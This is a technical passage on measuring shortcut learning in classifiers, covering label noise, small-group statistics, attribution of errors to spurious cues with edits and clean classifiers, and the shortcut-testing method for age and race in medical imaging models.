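A wrong label can make a correct answer count as an error, and small groups are especially vulnerable to this. Suppose 1% of the landbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set were mislabeled "waterbird". These 35 pictures would join the 56 waterbirds on land and make up 38% of that group. If the same share of the group were mislabeled in a test set, a perfect classifier would score only 62% on it. Its recorded errors would also look like shortcut reliance, because it would have answered "landbird" for birds on land.

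Waterbirds has a fault of this kind. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) uses the dataset and lists 36 of its seabirds, including the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee. All three are land birds that live in thickets, grassland and woodland. The species table that Wang and colleagues published in 2026 also marks them as water birds.

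The three species are among about 46 that the 2026 table counts as water birds, and the source collection has roughly 60 photographs of each species, so they should make up about 6.5% of the waterbirds, or 42 of the 642 on land in the test set. If the network that Liu and colleagues trained in 2021 had classified all 42 as landbirds, they would account for nearly a quarter of its 176 errors in that group. The real share is probably lower, because the training set gives these species the same wrong label, and the network could have learned to call them waterbirds.

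The source collection also contains individual labeling errors. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) cites an earlier finding that about 4% of the collection's species labels are wrong. Most of these errors probably confuse similar species that are both landbirds or both waterbirds, and so do not affect the Waterbirds labels.

In other datasets, the rate of labeling errors differs widely between groups. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) found that 12.3% of the wildlife images in ImageNet, a large collection used to train image classifiers, have incorrect labels. In 65% of the bird classes, under 5% of the images were mislabeled, while in 40% of the reptile classes, more than 25% were. Lower accuracy on reptiles could therefore come partly from incorrect labels.

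Wrong labels can change which model looks better. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* reports that, on ImageNet with corrected labels, the smaller network ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if originally mislabelled examples became 6% more prevalent. In a group with many wrong labels, the worse model may therefore score higher. Experts can check for this by relabelling a sample of the worst group without seeing the model's answers. The sample should include pictures that the model apparently got right, because correcting only the recorded errors can raise the score but not lower it.

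Wrong group labels tend to hide a gap rather than create one. If 5% of examples belong to the minority groups and 5% of the background labels are wrong, half of the apparent minority examples come from the majority. The shortcut model's minority error would then appear to be about 11% instead of 22%. The effect is much smaller in a balanced test set such as Waterbirds'.

Mistakes in group labels also weaken fixes that depend on those labels. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) analysed reweighting and downsampling, which discards majority examples until the groups are equal in size. They proved that, in an idealised setting with unlimited data, both methods have the same worst-group accuracy, which falls as group labels become noisier. When half of the labels are wrong, neither method does better than standard training.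 With 5% minority examples and 5% noise, their formula implies that minority examples make up 25% of the downsampled data instead of the intended 50%. A failure of rebalancing therefore doesn't rule out shortcut reliance, because the group labels may be at fault.

### Chance in small groups

A group's measured accuracy also depends on which examples happened to enter the test set. If the true accuracy is p and the group has n independent test examples, the standard error is

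$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true value. The table applies this to the accuracies Liu and colleagues reported.

| Group | Test examples | Accuracy | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 642 | 72.6% | 1.8 points | 69–76% |
| Landbird on water | 2,255 | 73.3% | 0.9 points | 71–75% |
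| Blond men | 180 | 47.2% | 3.7 points | 40–55% |

The gaps to the majority groups are far too large to be chance, but the order of the two Waterbirds minority groups could easily reverse in a new sample. The formula covers only variation from the choice of test examples, and training adds more. When Yang and colleagues repeated standard training on Waterbirds three times, worst-group accuracy averaged 69.1% with a standard deviation of 4.7 points.

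Reporting the minimum makes matters worse, because it picks out whichever group was unlucky. If k groups have the same size and the same true accuracy p, the expected minimum is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{WGA}] \approx p - c_k\,\mathrm{SE}$$

The factor c_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four groups and 1.77 for 16. Suppose every group has 50 test images and the model's true accuracy is 90% on each. Exact binomial calculations give an expected worst-group accuracy of about 85.5% with four groups, 82% with 16 and 76% with 350, even though the model is equally accurate on all of them.

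The last case resembles NICO++, where crossing 60 classes with six attributes gives up to 360 groups. Yang and colleagues planned 50 test images for each group, but some groups must be smaller, because several methods scored exactly 33.3% or 25.0% in all three runs, and neither is possible with 50 images. Standard training scored 35.0%, which is too low for chance alone to explain if the groups were otherwise equal. But differences of a few points between methods could still depend on a handful of images.

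Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained over 5,000 models for *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, and found that every method struggled to close the gap between worst-group and average accuracy when the data had more groups. More groups may make the learning problem harder, but chance may also contribute, because the lowest measured group accuracy is expected to fall as the number of groups grows.

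An auditor can remove the selection effect by identifying the worst group on one half of the test data and measuring its accuracy on the other half. A gap due to chance will shrink on the second half, and a different group will often be the worst. Chen and colleagues also recommend significance tests when groups are small.

### Estimating how much the spurious correlation matters

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, tried to measure how much a spurious correlation contributes to a dataset's difficulty. They had noticed that methods rank differently on different benchmarks. In published results, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, and scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated. They suspected that the benchmarks measure different things.

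Their statistic, K, compares two versions of the same network on the worst test group. One, M_ERM, has standard training. The other, M_RW, has reweighted training, which penalises use of the shortcut:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

The numerator and denominator are the probabilities the two models give to the correct labels of the worst group. The size of the published K values suggests that they are averages per example. If so, and if the logarithms are natural, a K of 1.32 means the reweighted model typically gives the correct label about 3.7 times as much probability as the other model does. A K near zero means reweighting makes little difference.

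The next table compares K with the standard deviation of the group accuracies under standard training, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | K | Spread of group accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 1.00 | 19.4 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 |
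| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.8 |
| ImageNetBG (changed backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.7 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | −0.15 | 10.8 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 |

Reweighting helps on Waterbirds and hurts on NICO++, although the two have nearly the same spread, so the size of a gap is a poor guide to its cause. MetaShift has a spurious correlation between animals and indoor or outdoor scenes, yet its K is low. A correlation in the data does little harm if the core feature is easy enough to learn. CivilComments and MultiNLI are text datasets that require a different network, so their values can't be compared directly with the others.

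Bell and colleagues built two of the benchmarks as checks. Citybirds replaces the land and water backgrounds of Waterbirds with rural and urban scenes, and has the same K. Animals vs. Plants uses photographs from Europe and Asia, with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. A linear classifier on a pretrained network's representation identified the continent no better than chance, so the continent is of little use as a shortcut. The group accuracies still differ, but K is only 0.22.

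They also altered Waterbirds itself. K rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds or replaced them with plain grey. K became less reliable when they randomised some of the background labels, as expected from the work on noisy group labels.

These checks support K as a measure of spurious correlation, but they don't rule out class imbalance as another cause of high values. Giving the groups equal weight also gives the classes equal weight, since each class has the same number of groups. In the earlier example with 5% waterbirds and an irrelevant background, reweighting removes the −2.94 from the log-odds and raises accuracy on waterbirds from 32% to 84%. Although there is no shortcut, K is about 1.25, close to its value for the Waterbirds dataset.

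CheXpert seems to be a real case. Yang and colleagues classify it as having attribute and class imbalance but no spurious correlation, yet its K is slightly higher than Waterbirds'. The table compares worst-group accuracy in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where resampling balanced only the classes, with the best result Bell and colleagues obtained using group labels.

| Dataset | Standard training | Classes balanced | Best with group labels |
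|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 70.0% | 87.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 74.1% | 87.8% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 74.3% | 75.1% |

Balancing the classes achieves almost all of the improvement on CheXpert, about half on CelebA, and almost none on Waterbirds. These differences are large, although the two studies chose their training settings in slightly different ways. Class imbalance therefore probably contributes to the K on CelebA, which is the highest in the table. Animals vs. Plants also suggests that imbalance explains little of the K on Waterbirds, since the two datasets have equally unbalanced classes and K is still low on Animals vs. Plants. This comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ in difficulty, and imbalance matters more when the core feature is hard to recognise.

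A modified K could separate the two effects by using a model trained with balanced classes in the denominator instead of one with standard training. In the example with the irrelevant background, this version would be zero.

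## Which errors can be attributed to the shortcut?

The K statistic of Bell and colleagues describes a dataset, but an audit usually examines one model's wrong answers. An auditor can check whether each wrong answer matches the label associated with the shortcut, or change the shortcut and see whether the error disappears. These two methods can attribute different errors to the shortcut.

### Errors that match the shortcut

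In a shortcut-consistent error, the model predicts the class associated with the shortcut instead of the correct one, such as "landbird" for a gull in a forest. The rate of such errors has no single name. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) call it the attack success rate of a background in *Noise or Signal*, and Hidayat (2026) calls it the background-follow rate in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*

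With only two classes, every minority-group error is consistent with the shortcut, whatever caused it. If a model misclassifies a waterbird on a land background, its answer must be "landbird", which is also the label associated with that background. Counting shortcut-consistent errors therefore gives no information beyond the error rate.

Li and colleagues measure shortcut bias in a two-class task by the error rate on conflict examples. They prove that this rate equals the bias under their formal definition, which compares pairs of examples, if the classes are balanced and the model makes no errors where the shortcut and the core feature agree. The hard-bird model from the previous section almost meets the second condition, with a majority error of 0.1%. If the classes are balanced, its shortcut bias would be about 22% by either measure, although the model ignores the background.

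The count is more informative when there are more classes. With ten classes, an error unrelated to the background could be any of nine wrong answers, so errors that concentrate on the background's class suggest that the background matters. Hidayat tested this by pasting handwritten digits onto photographs. In training, each digit had its own set of backgrounds, so the background alone identified the digit. The test images reassigned the same backgrounds among the digits. When each digit had only one or two backgrounds, networks gave the background's digit almost every time. With eight backgrounds per digit, a single network got 71.3% of the test images right and gave the background's digit on 26.9%.

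Averaging the predictions of eight networks raised the accuracy to 88.4% and lowered the follow rate to 16.3%. These figures add to 104.7%, so at least 4.7% of the reassigned backgrounds must still have matched their digit. Following the background gives the right answer on those images, so a count of shortcut-consistent errors should exclude them.

Some shortcut-consistent errors also have other causes, because some classes simply look alike. To allow for this, an auditor can show the model the same objects with a neutral cue, such as a plain grey background, and subtract:

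$$\text{excess} = P\big(f(x_{\text{conflict}}) = c\big) - P\big(f(x_{\text{neutral}}) = c\big)$$

Here, c is the wrong class that the shortcut points to. Suppose a classifier distinguishes waterbirds, forest birds and desert birds. An auditor tests it on 200 waterbirds, first against a forest background and then against a plain grey one.

| Background | Answer: waterbird | Answer: forest bird | Answer: desert bird |
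|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 140 | 48 | 12 |
| Grey | 168 | 16 | 16 |

In front of the forest, 48 of the 60 errors are shortcut-consistent. But the model also calls 16 of these birds forest birds when there is no forest, so the excess is 24% − 8%, or 16 percentage points, which is 32 birds. Without the forest, total errors fall by only 28, from 60 to 32, apparently because the forest also changed a few wrong answers from "desert bird" to "forest bird".

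The subtraction works with two classes as well. The excess is then the difference between the two error rates.

### Cue-conflict images

The best-known test that sorts answers in this way concerns texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture in the style of another. They first checked that four networks recognised every source image (160 objects and 48 textures from 16 classes). They then made 1,280 combinations and left out the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same class.

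Each answer on the remaining images matches the shape, the texture or neither. When answers that matched neither are excluded, 77.9% of a ResNet-50's answers matched the texture, while 95.9% of human observers' answers matched the shape. If the task is to recognise shapes, each texture answer is a shortcut-consistent error.

The percentages leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers therefore gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. They tested many convolutional networks, the type that includes ResNet-50, on the same images. When the networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, an average of 4% of answers matched the shape and 21% the texture. When they could choose from only a few preselected classes, the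 figures were 20% and 30%. Based on these averages, shape answers rise from 16% to 40% of the answers that matched either cue, just because the networks had fewer labels to choose from.

The test also has no neutral baseline. Checking the source images rules out objects that were already hard to recognise, but style transfer can make an easy object unrecognisable. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the combined images seemed hard for both people and networks.

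In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that a preference between conflicting cues may not show what a network relies on in ordinary pictures. The texture in the conflict images also covers the background, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy after a filter smoothed away texture. It kept only 28% when they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes such as eyes and wheels. They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

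However, smoothing suppressed texture less than shuffling suppressed shape. Burgert and colleagues found that a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The smaller loss from smoothing may therefore be partly due to the weaker intervention.

### The shortcut rate for robots

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, apply a similar count to vision-language-action models, which control robots using camera images and a written instruction. In one experiment, the models learned two tasks in simulation, each requiring the robot to pick up a bowl from a different place. During training, each task always came with its own camera angle. In the test, the researchers swapped the angles, so each instruction came with the camera angle from the other task.

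The shortcut rate is the share of all crossed episodes in which the robot attempts the task that the camera angle suggests. An episode counts if the gripper is nearer the wrong bowl when it first closes. No episode can count as both a success and a shortcut, so subtracting both rates from 100% gives the rate of other failures. The table gives averages over three training runs for the largest difference in camera angle.

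| Model | Success, training pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Shortcut rate | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% | 51% |
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

All four models have similarly low success on the crossed pairs, but the shortcut rate shows that π0 and MiniVLA carried out the wrong task, while SmolVLA did not attempt it.

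The camera angle affected SmolVLA even though its shortcut rate was zero. Its success fell from 62% to 10% when the pairs were crossed, so most of its new failures must depend on the mismatch, but they don't match the task the angle suggests. A high rate doesn't always prove reliance either. With two bowls, a robot that chose between them at random would have a shortcut rate of up to 50%, and the experiment had no neutral camera angle whose rate could be subtracted.

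### Changing only the shortcut

A more direct test uses pairs of images that differ only in the shortcut. An error is shortcut-dependent if it disappears when only the shortcut is changed or neutralised. This definition doesn't require the error to match the shortcut, and it works with any number of classes.

It also distinguishes the two models that have the same group accuracies. In the linear example, a neutral background sets the average background measurement to zero, while a swapped background reverses its sign. The table gives the error rates on the same minority birds.

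| Background | Shortcut model | Hard-bird model |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting (original) | 21.8% | 21.9% |
| Neutral | 2.6% | 21.9% |
| Matching (swapped) | 0.1% | 21.9% |

The hard-bird model has no shortcut-dependent errors. For the shortcut model, the number depends on which background replaces the original. It misclassifies 218 of 1,000 minority birds. A neutral background corrects 192 of these errors, and a matching background corrects another 25, leaving one.

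Replacing a misleading background with a neutral one only removes the evidence for the wrong class, while a matching background also adds evidence for the right class, which can compensate for a bird that is hard to recognise. The model gets the 25 extra birds wrong even without a misleading background. A matching background hides those errors, so the neutral background gives the better estimate of how many errors the misleading background adds. The error with a neutral background is still slightly above the 2.3% of a model that puts no weight on the background, because noise in the background measurement still affects the score.

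*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) provides a similar comparison for text. Researchers trained a classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones. In under 1% of the training reviews, they inserted an actor's name associated with one of the two classes. They then tested the classifier on the same reviews with different names.

| Review | Error with conflicting name | Error with original name | Error with matching name |
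|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 45.7% | 15.9% | 3.2% |
| Negative | 66.6% | 30.1% | 12.6% |

For negative reviews, restoring the original name lowers the error by about 36 percentage points, while using a matching name lowers it by 54. The original name is a reasonable neutral cue here because it leaves the review as its author wrote it.

Comparing a matching cue with a neutral one instead measures how much the shortcut helps. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) trained sound classifiers on recordings in which the target sound came with a second sound, such as applause with laughter, then tested each classifier with and without the second sound. For four pairs of sounds, removing the second sound made the classifiers miss more examples of the target. It made no significant difference for dogs paired with clocks, so that correlation in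 the training data had not led to measurable reliance.

### Errors with more than one cause

Some errors happen only when two faults occur together. Suppose a sharp picture of a waterbird adds 1 to the score for "waterbird", a blurred one adds only 0.4, and a land background subtracts 0.6. The model answers "waterbird" if the total is positive.

| | Neutral background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
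| Sharp bird | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Blurred bird | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The model gets only the blurred bird on land wrong, and either a sharper picture or a neutral background would correct the error. An auditor who changes the background would attribute the error to the shortcut, and one who sharpens the bird would attribute it to blur. Both attributions are correct, so the shares of errors due to different causes can add up to more than 100%.

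Nearly all the shortcut model's errors in the linear example are of this kind. Its average score for a waterbird on land is 0.4, still positive, so an error usually also requires a bird that is harder than average to recognise. A neutral background removes 88% of the minority errors. Removing the core noise, so that every bird is as clear as the average one, would remove more than 99% of them. An auditor can therefore report how many errors disappear with a neutral background, but cannot attribute a unique share of the errors to the shortcut. Dividing each joint error equally between its causes would be a convention.

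Correct answers can also have joint causes. Xiao and colleagues tested a model on pictures with their original backgrounds, on the same objects against random backgrounds, and on the backgrounds alone. For around 35% of the pictures, the model got the original right but the object on a random background wrong, so it needed the original background. For some of these, it also got the background alone wrong, so it needed both the object and the background.

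Testing each shortcut separately can also miss an error that either of two shortcuts would cause on its own. Suppose a sharp bird adds 1 to the score, while a land background and a watermark associated with landbirds each subtract 1.2. The total is −1.4. Neutralising either shortcut alone raises it to −0.2, so the answer is still wrong. Neutralising both raises it to 1 and corrects the answer.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) tested networks trained to distinguish cats from dogs in pictures with eight added shortcuts, including a corner patch, a colour tint and a border. Randomising one shortcut rarely changed an answer because the others outweighed it. Counting changed answers revealed no shortcuts in three of five training runs, whereas measuring changes in the score revealed all eight. Auditors should therefore record scores as well as answers, and test suspected shortcuts both individually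 and together.

### Edits that change too much or too little

A paired test assumes that the edit changes only the shortcut. Real edits can also leave rough outlines or cut off part of the object, and the model may respond to these artefacts.

Xiao and colleagues measured this effect by pasting objects from nine ImageNet classes onto backgrounds taken either from other pictures of the same class or from a random class. For five networks trained on ImageNet, moving an object to another background of its own class lowered accuracy by 11 to 21 percentage points. Random backgrounds lowered it by a further 6 to 14 points. An auditor who compared only the original pictures with the random-background versions would have attributed the whole drop of 19 to 35 points to the change in background class, although in most of the networks more than half of it occurred with the same-class replacement.

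An auditor of Waterbirds can use the same control by moving a bird from one forest background to another. If that move also corrects the error, the auditor can't attribute the correction on a lake background entirely to the change from forest to lake.

Alavi's experiments show that a control edit has to be the same kind of edit as the one being tested. The method identifies possible shortcuts and tests whether editing them changes the model's score more than a control edit does. The test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type, when the controls were minor changes such as flips and crops. It confirmed none of them when placebo edits were used as the controls.

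Edits can also fail to change the shortcut. When Alavi used an image generator to replace backgrounds, the generator damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the type of background. If an error persists after a failed edit, auditors can't tell whether the shortcut caused it. Counting such errors as evidence against the shortcut would make the model look less reliant on it than it is, so auditors have to check both that the cue has changed and that the object has not.

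Replacing a cue with a neutral one may produce an unfamiliar picture, even if the edit is perfect. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, placed ImageNet objects on black, white and random-noise backgrounds. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs, with little difference between the three backgrounds for the networks tested. The loss of helpful scenery and the unfamiliarity of the new pictures may both contribute to this drop. In an audit of conflict examples, such unfamiliarity would add errors to the neutral condition and make the shortcut's effect look smaller.

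How much accuracy falls depends on which conflicting background is used. Bersch and colleagues ranked backgrounds by how different their original class was from the class of the pasted object, using the internal weights of ten trained classifiers. Across 35 models, accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the most similar backgrounds to the most different. Xiao and colleagues searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the model answer with the background's class. An auditor who tries enough backgrounds can make most answers look shortcut-dependent, so auditors should choose the backgrounds before the test and average the results over several of them.

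### Familiar and unseen backgrounds

An auditor can break the link between background and label by shuffling backgrounds from the training data or by using new ones. Hidayat's digit experiment used both methods. The table gives the accuracy with four training backgrounds per digit.

| Test backgrounds | One network | Average of eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, reassigned to other digits | 37.5% | 42.1% |
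| Never seen in training | 45.7% | 67.6% |

The model still associates a familiar background with the digit it accompanied in training, so the shuffled test measures accuracy when this shortcut leads to the wrong answer. The model has not learned to associate an unseen background with any digit, but such a background also differs from the training pictures in other ways. Accuracy was higher on unseen backgrounds in both cases, which is consistent with the model having learned the particular backgrounds.

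Unseen backgrounds were still far from neutral. The single network reached 45.7% on them, while a network that Hidayat trained and tested on digits without backgrounds reached about 94%, so the digits themselves were easy enough to recognise. The single network may have failed because it had learned less about digits, because new scenes happened to resemble old ones, or because cluttered backgrounds made the digits harder to pick out. Shuffled backgrounds are better for counting shortcut-consistent errors because each one, unlike an unseen background, is associated with a known class.

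### Comparison with a clean classifier

Auditors can't always edit the shortcut. Changing the apparent gender of a person in a CelebA portrait, for instance, could also alter the hair. Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score that compares the model with a second classifier instead:

$$\psi(f) = \left|1 - \frac{\mathrm{Acc}^{f}(S_{\min})}{\mathrm{Acc}^{*}(S_{\min})}\right|$$

S_min contains the examples from all minority groups. Acc^f is the model's accuracy on them, and Acc* is the accuracy of a "clean" classifier that does not use the shortcut. A score of zero means the two are equally accurate.

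In the linear example, the shortcut model has a minority accuracy of 78.2%. A clean classifier would reach 97.7% on the same birds, so the score is 1 − 78.2/97.7, or 0.20. The hard-bird model is clean, so its score is zero, although its minority accuracy is nearly the same. Unlike raw minority accuracy, the score adjusts for how hard the examples are.

Kumar and colleagues checked the spuriousness score on artificial sentences in which length was the shortcut. They changed the length directly and measured how much the model's predicted probability changed. The correlation between the change in probability and the score was 0.83. They couldn't make such edits on their real datasets, so there they relied on the score alone.

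The clean classifier is hard to obtain. Kumar and colleagues train it only on examples that share one value of the shortcut, so the shortcut can't help predict the label. In Waterbirds, this could mean using only the birds on land, but fewer than 2% of those in the training set are waterbirds, so the classifier would favour landbirds.

In the linear example, even the best classifier that ignores the background would get only about 83% of waterbirds right with these class proportions, compared with 97.7% if the classes were equally common. Calculated on waterbirds alone, the shortcut model's score would therefore fall from 0.20 to about 0.06. The model would seem to rely very little on the shortcut because it was being compared with a less accurate classifier.

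A poor clean classifier can also raise the score, because the formula takes the absolute value. If the model's minority accuracy is 78% and the clean classifier's is 60%, the score is 0.30, which is higher than it would be with a good clean classifier. An auditor should therefore report both accuracies and the direction of the difference.

Training a classifier on one background doesn't guarantee that its predictions will be unaffected by background. A network trained only on land backgrounds can't learn to link water with waterbirds, but it isn't trained to ignore water either, so the unfamiliar background may affect its predictions for landbirds on water.

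Data in which bird and background are unrelated would avoid these problems. Kirichenko and colleagues could make such data because their images were composites. Their worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with the correlation and 94.7% without it, and using these figures in place of the minority accuracies gives a score of about 0.22. An auditor working with natural photographs would have to collect enough examples of the rare combinations, and a shortage of those examples is often part of the original problem.

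## How can an audit test whether the shortcut causes the accuracy gap?

An auditor can paste a bird onto another background but can't change a patient's age in a chest X-ray the same way, because age affects many parts of the image at once and also affects the risk of disease. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for such attributes. The auditor leaves the images unchanged and trains many versions of a model that differ in how strongly they encode age. If the model's errors depend more on age in the versions that encode it more strongly, age is probably acting as a shortcut.

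Their main example is pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in a public collection of chest X-rays. The network has a feature extractor, which turns the X-ray into a representation, and a head, which predicts effusion from that representation. To measure how strongly the representation encodes age, they trained a linear probe to predict age from it. When the network had been trained in the standard way, the probe was off by 11.9 years on average. Guessing the mean age for everyone gives an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The effusion network therefore encoded some information about age.

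### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

Brown and colleagues add a second head that predicts age from the same representation. Both heads train together, and a factor λ scales the effect of the age head on the extractor's parameters θ:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{effusion}} + \lambda\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{age}}\right)$$

The two L terms are the losses of the two heads, ∇ is the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and η is the step size. A positive λ makes age easier to predict from the representation, while a negative λ reverses the age gradient, so each step changes the extractor to make age harder to predict. Setting λ to zero gives an ordinary effusion model. Brown and colleagues trained 125 models, five at each of 25 values of λ between −0.1 and 0.1, and then used a new probe to measure each model's age encoding.

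They also needed a measure of the gap. Age is continuous, so there are no natural groups to compare. Instead, they fitted one logistic regression to the model's answers for patients with effusion (y = 1) and another for patients without it (y = 0):

$$\log\frac{P(\text{positive} \mid \text{age}, y)}{P(\text{negative} \mid \text{age}, y)} = a_y + b_y \cdot \text{age}, \qquad \text{separation} = \frac{|b_1| + |b_0|}{2}$$

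If a model uses old age as a sign of effusion, it will miss more cases among younger patients and produce more false positives among older ones, so both regression slopes will be positive. A separation of 0.01 means that the odds of a positive prediction change by about 10.5% per decade of age, and 0.02 means about 22%. Because the regressions fit a steady trend with age, the measure can miss a gap that affects the youngest and oldest patients equally.

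The last step is to compute the Spearman correlation between age-prediction error and separation across the models. This statistic compares the rank orders of the two quantities and runs from −1 to 1. Brown and colleagues excluded models whose AUC for effusion was below 0.8. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a random patient with effusion a higher score than a random patient without it.

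### Results for effusion and enlarged hearts

A larger age-prediction error means that the model encodes age more weakly. If the model uses age as a shortcut, weaker encoding should go with a smaller accuracy gap, so the prediction error and the gap should be negatively correlated.

Brown and colleagues ran the test on three versions of the data. In the original version, patients with effusion were about three years older on average. To strengthen the link between age and effusion, the researchers preferentially dropped older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. They also made a balanced version in which the average ages were almost equal. The AUC and separation in the table are for models without the age head.

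| Training data | Mean age without / with effusion | AUC | Separation | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.2 / 51.3 | 0.882 | 0.011 | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Stronger age link | 44.6 / 55.8 | 0.901 | 0.040 | −0.668 | under 0.001 |
| Balanced | 50.0 / 50.1 | 0.883 | 0.002 | 0.116 | 0.22 |

The correlation is strongest where the age link is strongest, and it is not significant on the balanced data. With the stronger link, reversing the age gradient roughly halved the separation and slightly lowered AUC. Balancing the data reduced it much more, without lowering AUC.

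The experiment also shows that how well a model encodes age is a poor guide to its separation. Models with an age-prediction error between 8.5 and 9.5 years encoded age about equally well. Their average separation was 0.0016 when trained on balanced data and 0.0384, or 24 times as large, when trained with the stronger link.

A significant correlation between encoding and the gap can also be negative. On the original data, models that encoded age better had smaller gaps in detecting any abnormality. Brown and colleagues suggest that these models made too little use of age. If so, suppressing the encoding would widen the gap.

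They also applied the test to race, using the CheXpert X-rays and the task of detecting cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. In these data, 19.8% of the Black patients and 11.5% of the White patients had the condition. They measured race encoding by the AUC of a race predictor, which rises with stronger encoding, so a positive correlation between encoding and the gap in error rates indicates a shortcut here. The correlation was 0.469 (p < 0.001). Some of the models were just as accurate as the ordinary model and had a smaller gap.

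### The acne classifier

Brown and colleagues then tested a classifier of skin conditions, looking only at acne. It had all the usual warning signs of a shortcut:

- **Correlation in the data.** Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others.
- **Encoding.** A probe could read age from the representation with an error of 9.6 years. A dedicated age network reached 7.3, and guessing the mean gave 13.3.
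- **A large gap.** The classifier missed acne much more often in older patients. Separation was between 0.058 and 0.076, higher than for effusion even with the strengthened age link.

The correlation between age-prediction error and separation was only −0.177, with a p-value of 0.07. Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning does not appear to be the main cause of the gap. The gap may instead arise because acne looks different in older patients, because there are too few examples of it at that age, or because the labels or photographs are worse.

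That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The p-value implies that the correlation was calculated from about 100 models, which gives an approximate 95% interval of −0.36 to 0.02. The acne result therefore makes a correlation as strong as −0.668 very unlikely, but it is compatible with −0.224, the correlation in the original effusion data that counted as evidence of a shortcut.

The acne test was also less sensitive than the effusion test. It used 1,925 test patients, compared with 17,723 for effusion, so it measured each model's separation less precisely, and such noise pulls a correlation towards zero. Age encoding also hardly changed for many mid-range values of λ. Brown and colleagues warn that the test is unreliable when the intervention doesn't cover a wide range of encoding or when some subgroups are small.

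A null result gives an auditor a reason to look for other causes, but it doesn't rule out the shortcut as a cause. It also doesn't show that the model ignores age, because a model could use age to improve its predictions without widening the gap.

Brown and colleagues note that the test detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure its strength. The p-value depends partly on how many models the auditor trains, and tiny but consistent changes in the gap can produce a strong rank correlation. An auditor can get a better idea of the shortcut's strength by checking how much of the gap remains in the models that encode the attribute least.

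The researchers checked the test's error rates on handwritten digits, with a small coloured square as the shortcut. When colour and label were only weakly related, so the network did not need the shortcut, the test gave a significant result in 3 of 50 cases, about the 5% expected by chance. When the relation was strong, the test detected the shortcut in all 50.

### Damage to other information

Reversing the age gradient can also remove information the model needs to recognise the disease. Some features may indicate both age and illness, and in the original effusion data, models that encoded age less had a lower AUC.

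Such damage could produce a false positive. A model that gives every patient the same answer has a separation of zero, because its answers don't vary with age. If suppressing age pushes models towards giving everyone the same answer, the gap will shrink as the encoding weakens, even without a shortcut. The AUC cut-off of 0.8 excludes the worst cases, but Brown and colleagues describe it as arbitrary.

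Suppressing age in the balanced data produced no significant correlation, but this is only a partial check because the gap was already close to zero and could hardly shrink. The race result is harder to explain by damage to the model, because the gap shrank without a loss of accuracy. In other cases, an auditor could limit the comparison to models with similar AUCs.

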